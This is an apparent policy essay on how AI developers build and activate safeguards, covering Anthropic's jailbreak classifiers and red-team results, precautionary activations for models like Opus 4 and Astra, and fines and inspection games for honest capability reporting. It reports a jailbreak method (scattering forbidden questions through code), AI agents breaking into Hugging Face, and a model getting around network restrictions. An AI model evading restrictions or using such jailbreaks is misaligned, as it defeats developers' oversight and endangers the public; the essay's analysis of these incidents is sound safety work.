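Anthropic had a working defence against jailbreaks before it needed one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) described it in January 2025, four months before the company first activated its stronger weapons protections. The defence adds two models. One checks what the user asks, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content.

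Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Nobody found one in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. A more practical version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The human attackers did not test this version, so the best evidence of strength and the best figures on refusals and compute come from different systems.

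The paper called these costs compatible with deployment. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported that the costs had limited deployment. The newer paper describes three further designs. The table's overhead column is a rough estimate that applies the newer paper's ratios to the original 23.7%. Because the models differ, it shows only the approximate scale of the savings.

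| Design | Reported cost | Rough overhead | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 23.7% overhead | 24% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | About 50% more than the first design | 36% | 9 |
| A small classifier that passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one | 5.4 times cheaper than the second design | 7% | 9 |
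| The same, with a probe | Over 40 times cheaper than the second design | 1% | Lowest of the four |

A probe is a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The final design flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or about one exchange in 2,000. The first three rates are based on small counts (13, 2 and 5 weaknesses), but the drop in computing cost is too large to be measurement noise.

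The second design cost more because attackers had found ways around the first, for instance by scattering a forbidden question through computer code. So safeguards don't always get cheaper over time, and a developer that starts early can work through an expensive stage before it needs the finished safeguard.

### How the policy got them built

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making the company's protections stronger than they would otherwise have been. Researchers worked on classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But he attributes much of the policy's effect to coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into customer-facing systems. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure partners who offer Claude on their own platforms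 used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous.

The policy set a public goal that the company's leaders supported, and provided an officer who met regularly with the departments involved. Anthropic also published a report on how its protections met the standard. Karnofsky says that when someone proposes weakening a protection, colleagues often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

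He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. A critic who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* doubts that the effort achieved much, and estimates that about ten hours' work is enough to jailbreak any model. The critic says they spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Cunningham and colleagues report that successful attackers needed longer, 27 hours on average, to find a universal jailbreak for the first design, and that experts with automated tools also found some for the third. Tens of hours is not much for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon, so the critic had a point about the earlier designs. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in more than 1,700 hours of testing, although Anthropic organised those tests itself.

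### A target nobody could reach

Anthropic's higher thresholds called for protection against state-backed hackers, a much harder safeguard that Karnofsky saw no way to build in time. He cites RAND, a research organisation, which says that its highest level of security is not currently achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

When no safeguard is available, K becomes the cost of stopping for an unknown time. If K were 1,000 in the running example, honest testing would cost 202 and not testing would still cost 12, which fits the pressure Karnofsky described. The distant target also failed to speed up the security work, which lacked the urgency that had produced the classifiers. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a choice between desperate projects that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that the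 requirement wouldn't apply soon.

Anthropic's nearer security target had mixed results. It led the company to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes model weights slow to steal because the files are large. But staff disagreed about whether the target included stopping skilled employees who already had access. Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from ordinary security work that guards against many kinds of attack.

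### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky concludes that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a race, where he goes faster trying for a personal record than for a world record. He also wants targets to be clearly worth the effort, since a safeguard can be achievable and still be a poor use of staff time. Anthropic dropped its unreachable obligations in February 2026 and now publishes a roadmap of safety goals. While drafting the roadmap, the company asked who would have to help meet each goal and whether those people thought it was achievable.

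The classifiers and the state-level security goal fit this rule well, but both cases come from one company and from the person who proposed the rule. A more basic weakness is that the safeguards a developer can achieve don't necessarily match how dangerous its model is. In the earlier example, the average harm to outsiders from an unprotected dangerous model was 500. An achievable safeguard that prevented half of this harm would leave 250, even if the developer met its target in full and on time.

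The developer also judges what is achievable, and it has an incentive to set that level low. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, calls even the best practice that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "woefully inadequate". Karnofsky accepts part of this objection. He says that goals chosen for achievability can't also be derived from what would keep risk low, and he doesn't believe voluntary policies can keep it low by themselves.

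The rule therefore seems sound for planning work but unsafe for deciding whether to train or release a model. That decision should depend on which safeguards the danger requires. If the developer can't achieve them, it should publish the shortfall. It should also say how much time it allowed for building safeguards, because a delay may make more of them possible.

### The pre-training delay of November 2026

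On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a delay. The company had put off pre-training its next model (the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as voluntary. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (training that makes a model behave as people intend) than the company had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

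Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was using the delay to work on safety and security. It had moved dozens of technical staff to these projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei described that number as typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry, but it still lends some support to Karnofsky's worry about ordinary security.

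Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did the previous year. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have minded, though a share price can move for many reasons.

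In February, Karnofsky had written that he didn't expect any leading company to slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. The delay doesn't clearly prove him wrong, because Amodei didn't say the policy required it. But it shows that a company in a close race will sometimes accept a delay to improve its safeguards.

Delaying before training has advantages over delaying after a bad test result. The model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal it, and the developer has no score to explain away. Staff are also under less pressure to declare the safeguards good enough, because there is no finished product waiting to be released.

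But outsiders can't easily verify such a delay. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Neither had evidence, but a dated training plan from before the decision, along with records of how the company used its computers, could settle the question. Anthropic also hasn't said what level of security would satisfy it, so an outsider couldn't tell in January whether it had met its own standard.

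### Planning for a forecast crossing

A developer can prepare in time only if it estimates when a model will cross the threshold. In an invented example, a developer estimates a 10% chance of a crossing within 10 months and a 50% chance within 16. The safeguards usually take 5 months to build but could take 8. If the developer plans for a crossing in month 16 and 5 months of work, it will start in month 11, when a model may already have crossed the threshold. If it plans for a crossing in month 10 and 8 months of work, it will start in month 2.

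1. **Define the safeguards from the threat.** The developer should write down whom the safeguards must stop before it asks what is feasible, and do this one level ahead. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define each safety level by the time it reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that by May 2025 the company had published thresholds for the next level, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.
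2. **Forecast a range of dates and plan for the early end.** The developer should update the range after every test, and bring the start date forward if a model reaches an alert threshold early.
3. **Count all the work.** The schedule should include customer exemptions, partners' platforms and complaints as well as research.
4. **Build a rough version early.** Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends treating early safety practices like early products, which a company releases and then improves. A developer can first run a classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its final design, to learn how many harmless requests it would refuse.
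5. **Publish dated targets that outsiders can check.** One target might be a classifier that adds less than 5% to computing costs and withstands 1,000 hours of attack by people the developer doesn't employ.
6. **Decide in advance what happens if the safeguards are late.** The developer can first move staff to the work, and then delay the next training run until the safeguards pass a test that it has already specified. If the model already exists, the developer should restrict it to uses that its current safeguards can protect. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic held back some advanced models from general release and limited the internal use of another. If the developer can't build a safeguard at all, it should say so publicly, ask governments for the help it needs, and name the capability level it won't train past in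 the meantime. It should not raise the threshold to fit the safeguards it has.

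## Why developers sometimes activate safeguards before they must

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards to models that they had not shown to be dangerous. This is precautionary activation, or applying an obligation before anyone establishes that a model has crossed the threshold. In the running example, a developer that counted only its own costs preferred not to find out whether its model was dangerous, so it would probably not pay for safeguards while it was still unsure.

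### Four models

The table relies mainly on the companies' own accounts in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against weapons-related misuse and theft of model weights.

| Date | Model | What the evidence showed | What the developer activated | Known cost |
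|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons | ASL-3, including classifiers for biological weapons and over 100 security controls | "Moderate" extra computing and some blocked harmless requests; the launch went ahead |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Safeguards for High capability in biology and chemistry | The launch went ahead |
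| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution | Safeguards against cyber misuse | The launch went ahead |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | After a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Isolated test environments, tighter network access and monitoring of all work with tools | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls |
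| 1 September 2026 | Astra | The model built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system | Stronger refusals and monitoring of public use | Delays to parts of development and release; only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities at first |

The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. In a trial described in the model's system card, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with the model scored 63% on average and people with only basic internet resources scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53. By Anthropic's analysis, a ratio up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out danger. That judgment seems fair, because each group had only 8 to 10 people. If the control group had averaged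 22%, well within the margin of error, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the acceptable limit.

Other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one virology task, and Anthropic took scores above 0.8 as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

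ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, was also an unclear case. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* finds that on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, it performed much like o3, an older model that OpenAI had placed below High. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* adds that it looked riskier than earlier models on some tests. OpenAI activated safeguards for it as a precaution, and later did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

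### How the Astra decision unfolded

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and it announced this the next day. By 18 August it required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and many training and evaluation jobs were still paused until engineers could move them to safer systems. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after its first statement, it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

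The evidence had become much stronger by then. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of an operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

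### The companies' reasons

Anthropic decided to protect its next top model soon after it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, before it had test results for Opus 4. It said it wanted the protections in place before it might need them, and wanted to start early because it expected to improve them through use. OpenAI called its decision on ChatGPT agent a "precautionary approach". For Astra, it said that the public and the security community should know about a possible shift in capabilities, and compared its response with its June 2025 preparations for High biology capability.

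These reasons are plausible, but a company would probably give them whatever its motives. Comparing the cases is more informative.

### When precaution pays

A small extension of the earlier calculation shows when even a selfish developer would take precautions. Suppose that after an unclear test the chance that the model is over the threshold is r. Safeguards cost K for certain, and releasing the model without them costs rL on average, so the developer applies them if

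K < rL.

Suppose r = 0.4 and L = $60 million (invented figures), so rL = $24 million. The developer would pay $10 million to switch on safeguards it had already built, but not $100 million to build them from scratch. If fear of a scandal raised L to $300 million, rL would be $120 million, and the developer would pay even the $100 million.

Most explanations of why developers activate safeguards early involve K, L or r. Ready-made safeguards or good publicity lower the effective K. Fear of scandal and staff concern for people outside the company raise L. Visible danger raises r. A rule that requires safeguards in doubtful cases works differently, because a developer that keeps its promises no longer has a choice.

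### Ready safeguards and rules that cover doubt

If developers activate safeguards early mainly because the safeguards are ready, they should do so soon after building them, even if test results have hardly changed. ChatGPT agent fits this pattern best, because its scores were close to o3's but OpenAI had been strengthening its biology safeguards since o3. Opus 4 fits too, since Anthropic had described its classifiers in January 2025 and planned to use ASL-3 whatever the tests found.

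However, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and kept it under the weaker protections, even though it presumably could have used the same classifiers. Sonnet 4's ratio in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial was 1.70. The different treatment suggests that the test results mattered, or that Anthropic still wanted to avoid the extra computing and blocked requests. Readiness also doesn't explain why the companies built the safeguards, and it doesn't fit Astra, because OpenAI had to pause work on Astra until the new controls were ready.

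Anthropic's policy arguably required its "precautionary" decision to activate stronger protections for Opus 4. The policy at the time required them if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic couldn't make that determination for Opus 4, but it could for Sonnet 4, and it didn't activate the protections for that model. We would expect both decisions if the company was following its policy.

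OpenAI wrote its obligations for models that "reach" a threshold. That wording leaves more room to wait for proof, so acting without proof was more of a choice for OpenAI. It had promised to halt development of models at the Critical level, but it began pausing work on Astra while still unsure whether the model had reached that level. The framework explains why OpenAI had a plan ready, but it doesn't fully explain why the company used the plan so early.

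### Scandal, conviction and publicity

If developers activate safeguards because they fear liability or scandal, activations should follow incidents and public anger. Astra fits this well, since OpenAI announced its doubts less than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a wave of security incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but said the incident had underscored the urgency.

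The earlier cases fit this explanation less well, because neither company linked them to an incident. Fear of embarrassment may still have played a part. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies, expected them to work partly because companies would be embarrassed to miss a standard they had publicly associated with safety. Anthropic had such a standard in 2025, and releasing Opus 4 without ASL-3 would have invited awkward questions about that standard.

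Staff conviction is harder to test as an explanation because it fits every case. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether their most advanced internal models could be released safely. That report appeared after the Astra decision, and employees' concern doesn't show that executives acted on it. Better evidence would be company records showing that a developer had adopted a costly restriction without announcing it.

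The most cynical explanation is advertising, since calling a model dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. AsiaOne's headline *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) conveys both messages. OpenAI's September announcement also included flattering comparisons, such as Astra refusing 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Precaution can also earn praise from experts. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, commends OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence.

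A company that only wanted publicity would choose safeguards that did little harm to its business and keep selling the capability it was boasting about. The 2025 cases are consistent with that, although a warning that a model "may help novices make biological weapons" seems a poor way to market an office assistant. The publicity explanation fits Astra poorly because OpenAI delayed the product and withheld its most marketable cyber abilities from most customers. Publicity may have made the announcement less painful, but it probably didn't outweigh the delay and restrictions.

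### Danger too visible to deny

A developer might also act because it expects others to discover the danger soon. If so, activations should follow strong evidence that outsiders could check. OpenAI's September statement fits this explanation, because outsiders can test whether an attack on a browser works, and OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the affected software's maintainers.

This explanation fits the August statement less well, because outsiders had seen no evidence and OpenAI called its own evidence preliminary. OpenAI may have expected the danger to become obvious within weeks, which is what happened. The explanation fails for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, whose developers could have defended a decision not to activate safeguards.

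In the 2025 cases, developers therefore seem to have acted mostly because the safeguards were easy to adopt and because they were willing to treat doubt as a reason to act, as Anthropic's policy already said it would. Stronger evidence and a higher L after a scandal seem to explain Astra better. But two companies and four models are too few to separate explanations that overlap this much. GPT-5.3-Codex hardly helps, because it fits several of the explanations and OpenAI's critics later disputed whether the company had applied all the safeguards it was supposed to apply.

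### Nine months without an answer

Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

He calls the range between those two points a "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time. If Anthropic's policy had required proof of danger, the protections might still have been off in February 2026. They may also have been guarding against a danger that didn't exist during those months. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove them if further tests cleared the model, but its current policy commits it to maintaining or improving them.

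How long a developer can tolerate such doubt depends on what the safeguards cost. In a hypothetical case where the doubt lasts nine months, safeguards at $1 million a month would cost $9 million, while a pause at $50 million a month would cost $450 million. Karnofsky opposes committing a company to pause alone in the grey zone, partly because he thinks outsiders would see it as crying wolf. The Opus 4 case supports applying affordable safeguards under uncertainty, but it gives much less support for expecting a company to stop work for as long as the uncertainty lasts.

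### How much Astra changes the picture

In every precautionary activation in the table before August 2026, the developer added filters and security but kept the product on sale, and some users met more refusals. These cases show that companies will accept moderate burdens before they have proof, but not what companies would do if precaution threatened a major launch.

Astra is better evidence because OpenAI slowed training and restricted access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. According to Fortune, this was also the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety.

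But the Hugging Face break-in also contributed to the slowdown, and some of the security work would have been necessary even if Astra had been harmless. Outsiders can't measure the delay to the release, because OpenAI hadn't announced a date. The burdens most clearly due to the Astra finding are the paused internal work, the extra monitoring and the limits on access.

Developers showed more restraint that autumn. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for a time. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, after one of them got around network restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI has since said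 that it did this despite losing ground to competitors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. These episodes make it harder to argue that companies never make large sacrifices for safety. They are weaker evidence about capability triggers, because the 11-day halt was a response to an incident and the other decisions weren't clearly responses to doubt about a particular threshold.

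### The activations that never happened

The table is seriously biased because it includes only decisions that companies announced. A developer that activates safeguards early after an unclear result has good reasons to publicise it, including the praise that OpenAI received, but one that does nothing after the same result has no reason to mention it.

Anthropic decided not to activate the safeguards for Sonnet 4 and published the details, so readers can question the decision. The model scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology tasks, where Anthropic treated scores between 0.5 and 0.8 as a reason for more testing. The weapons-planning trial used an earlier version, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned further tests but didn't expect them to change its decision. The decision is defensible because outside experts had found the model similar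 to Sonnet 3.7.

In the same situation, another developer could get similar scores, decide that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, and release it with its usual protections. The developer would write "below threshold" in the system card without giving the scores, or leave out the test. Staff might have disagreed with the decision, but outsiders would see an ordinary launch. Nobody could add this case to the table unless an employee disclosed it or an investigator obtained the records.

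A few such cases could greatly change how cautious developers appear. Suppose developers get 20 unclear results. They activate safeguards after 5 and announce all 5, but publish details of only one of the other 15. An outsider would see six cases and conclude that developers take precautions 83% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

A count of announced activations therefore can't show how often developers activate safeguards when test results are unclear. Measuring that requires a list of all the unclear results, including those after which the developer did nothing. A rule could require developers to report every inconclusive test to a regulator, along with the scores, the decision and the reasons for it. The regulator could then compare models with similar results and see whether developers activated safeguards as readily for models that would have been expensive to delay as for the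 others.

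## Setting penalties and inspections so that honest reporting pays

A duty to report inconclusive tests works only if a developer expects to lose more by hiding a result than by reporting it. Economists have studied this problem in crime, tax and product safety since the 1960s. Their models show how large fines and how frequent inspections must be, and that a poorly targeted fine can make a firm test less.

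### The fine that makes honesty cheaper

Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime is the usual starting point. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) explains that deterrence in this model depends on the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For a firm that cares only about averages, a one-in-four chance of paying 160 deters as well as a certain fine of 40. Because inspections cost money and larger fines don't, the model implies that regulators should inspect rarely and set the highest possible fine.

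In the running example, an honest test costs the developer 22 and a weak test that always passes costs 14 (invented figures, in millions of dollars). Assume that an untested model counts as over the threshold, so skipping the test makes no sense. Now suppose that a regulator fines the developer F if it discovers that a model which passed is really over the threshold, and that it discovers one such model in four. The model has a 20% chance of being over, so the weak test costs

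14 + 0.2 × 0.25 × F.

This is more than 22 once F is above 160.

This figure does not depend on the chance that the model is dangerous. Each dangerous model that the test misses saves the developer K − L = 40, the cost of the obligation minus the developer's own loss from releasing the model unprotected. If d is the chance of discovery, the fine must therefore exceed (K − L)/d. The same fine deters a developer from using a partly weak test. A test that catches four dangerous models in ten saves the developer less but also leads to the fine less often, and the two effects cancel out.

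Changing what the regulator punishes matters more. The table gives the fine needed under three rules.

| Chance of discovery | Fine for missing a dangerous model | The same, if discovery also imposes the obligation before any loss | Fine for running a weak test, dangerous model or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 16 |
| 25% | 160 | 120 | 32 |
| 10% | 400 | 360 | 80 |
| 5% | 800 | 760 | 160 |

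A fine for the weak test itself can be much smaller because the regulator can also impose it when the model turns out to be harmless. The regulator can impose it before anyone gets hurt, too. But inspectors must be able to tell a weak test from a thorough one. The required fine also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. If that chance were 80% instead of 20%, the fine at a one-in-four chance of discovery would have to be 128.

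*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for companies that hold data. They comply if compliance costs less than the chance of detection times the sum of the fine and their loss. The paper recommends working on detection more than on the fine, which makes sense in its formula because the chance of detection multiplies both the fine and the loss.

### Why inspectors can't settle on always or never

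So far we have assumed a fixed chance of discovery, but a regulator chooses how often to inspect based on what it expects developers to do. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes this as a game between an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking a rule.

This small version uses invented figures. The developer chooses an honest test or a weak one. An inspection costs the regulator 3 and always detects a weak test. The developer must then run an honest test and pay a fine, so its total cost is 54: 2 for the weak test, 22 for the honest test and 30 for the fine. An undetected weak test exposes the public to the expected harm of 100 from the earlier example. Each cell gives the developer's cost, then the cost to the regulator and the public.

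| | Honest test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 22; 3 | 54; 3 |
| Don't inspect | 22; 0 | 14; 100 |

No fixed pair of choices by the regulator and the developer is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the developer tests honestly and the inspections waste money. If the regulator then stops inspecting, the developer switches to the weak test, and the regulator has to start inspecting again.

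In the stable solution, each side acts partly at random, in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing its strategy. If p is the chance of an inspection, the developer is indifferent when 14 + 40p = 22, so p is 20%. If w is the chance of a weak test, the regulator is indifferent when 100w = 3, so w is 3%.

Oddly, a higher fine doesn't reduce weak testing in this solution. Raising it from 30 to 70 lowers the inspection rate to 10%, but developers still run weak tests 3% of the time, because that figure depends only on the regulator's costs. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied this kind of game to criminals and the police. *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries* finds that under a wide range of conditions a larger fine doesn't change a firm's behaviour and only makes the agency inspect less.

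I would not build a policy on the strict version of that result.

In laboratory experiments, people respond to penalties more than the theory predicts, but higher penalties still reduce inspection, according to the review in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026).

The result also depends on the regulator making a new choice each time. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses the case where the inspector instead announces a strategy and commits to it. In the example, suppose the regulator credibly promises to inspect 21% of tests, chosen at random. A weak test then costs the developer 22.4 on average, so the developer tests honestly. The regulator spends about 0.6 per test, whereas without commitment the inspections and the remaining harm together cost 3. Commitment also makes a larger fine useful again, because it lets the regulator promise fewer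 inspections.

The promise to keep inspecting is hard to keep, because once every developer tests honestly, inspections find no violations and somebody will propose cutting the budget. A law that fixes a minimum inspection rate would protect against this.

Inspections also have to be unpredictable. Avenhaus worked out how often inspectors should check tickets on Munich's public transport, and his model predicted that fines would just cover the cost of the checks. A newspaper reported in 1997 that the fines covered only about half. He thinks one likely reason is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors. Similarly, a developer that knows which tests a regulator usually examines could do those tests well and neglect the rest.

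### Paying developers to come forward

A regulator can avoid some of these inspections by setting a lower fine for developers that report their own violations. A developer that faces a one-in-four chance of a fine of 160 expects to lose 40. If the fine after a voluntary report is 40, the developer is no worse off by reporting, and breaking the rule is no more attractive than before.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two benefits of self-reporting. The authority doesn't have to detect the people who report, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Suppose a regulator inspects a quarter of 100 developers. If 60 of them report a violation, it can inspect a quarter of the remaining 40, which takes 10 inspections instead of 25. It has to keep inspecting developers that don't report at the same rate, or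 not reporting becomes the better choice.

A capability trigger needs a bigger discount than this, because a developer that reports takes on the obligation as well as the fine. Suppose a developer learns after release that its model is over the threshold, and the full fine is 200. Staying silent costs it 60 + 0.25 × 200 = 110 on average. Reporting costs 100 for the obligation plus the reduced fine, so the developer gains by reporting only if the reduced fine is below 10. The ordinary rule of charging the expected fine would set the reduced fine at 50, so the developer would stay silent.

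In this example, a very small fine for late reports doesn't reward developers for testing badly at first, because a developer that reports late must still meet the full obligation. But the developer may have earned money from an unprotected model in the meantime, and the regulator should recover that money separately.

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced the punitive part of its fines for companies that find violations through their own audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. The EPA can still recover what a company gained by breaking the rule.

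The evidence on this policy is mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those that the EPA's ordinary enforcement found. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. This fits the calculation, because a company loses little by confessing to something that is cheap to fix. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement action. So leniency seems to work best alongside inspections, and a regulator that receives many reports shouldn't assume that they include the serious cases.

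### When silence gives the answer away

In some markets, firms disclose bad news even without the threat of a fine for hiding it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how this can happen when everyone knows that a firm has the information and the firm can prove it at no cost.

Suppose five developers have tested their models and the danger scores are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 (invented numbers). Customers can't see individual scores, so they treat any silent developer as average, at 30. The developers with 10 and 20 gain by publishing. The average among the silent ones then rises to 40, so the developer with 30 publishes too. That raises the average to 45, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 50 is still silent, and everyone can now work out its score.

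The process breaks down if a silent developer might not have tested, an exception associated with Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, a paper on why managers withhold information. Suppose that there are many developers, that the five scores are equally common, and that only half of the developers at each score have run the test. Those that tested and got 10, 20 or 30 publish. Those that got 40 or 50 stay silent, because customers can't distinguish them from untested developers and estimate the danger of any silent developer at about 34. Publishing would make them look more dangerous.

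Capability tests are closer to the second case. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer ran a test, let alone how well. A public register of planned tests would reduce this doubt, but Dahm and colleagues report earlier work in which registers of clinical trials could not stop selective reporting. A developer could still claim that its registered test was inconclusive. In the same work, a voluntary database of results led firms to reveal everything, because a firm that had learned nothing could prove it.

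A firm's silence doesn't always mean its product is bad, either. Hotz and Xiao show that a firm with a good product may keep quiet if more information would make customers more sensitive to price and start a price war.

Firms that choose their own tests may also choose uninformative ones. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A system card that contains only the result "below threshold" is much like a pass/fail certificate, so a regulator that wants the card to be more informative should set the pass mark itself.

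### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Compulsory disclosure is meant to prevent sellers from hiding bad results by staying silent, but it can also discourage them from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) concludes that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

Mandatory disclosure can discourage testing because it changes how buyers interpret silence. When disclosure is voluntary and testing is cheap, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, so the seller may as well test and publish. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers assume that a silent seller hasn't tested, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, so the seller can avoid bad news by not testing.

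A fine for hiding results can have the same effect. Suppose the rule again imposes nothing on untested models, and publishing a clean result is worth 5 to the developer. If the developer hides a dangerous result, the regulator has a one-in-four chance of finding out.

| Developer's choice (invented figures, $ millions) | No fine | Fine of 100 | Fine of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 12 | 12 | 12 |
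| Test and report any result | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Test and hide a bad result | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Without a fine, the developer tests, publishes a clean result and hides a bad one. Any fine above 40 stops it from hiding results, but it then gives up testing, which leaves the public with less information than before. If the law also requires the test, the first row no longer applies. Honest reporting then becomes the cheapest choice once the fine exceeds 160, the same threshold as before, so a fine of 100 is still too small but a fine of 200 is enough.

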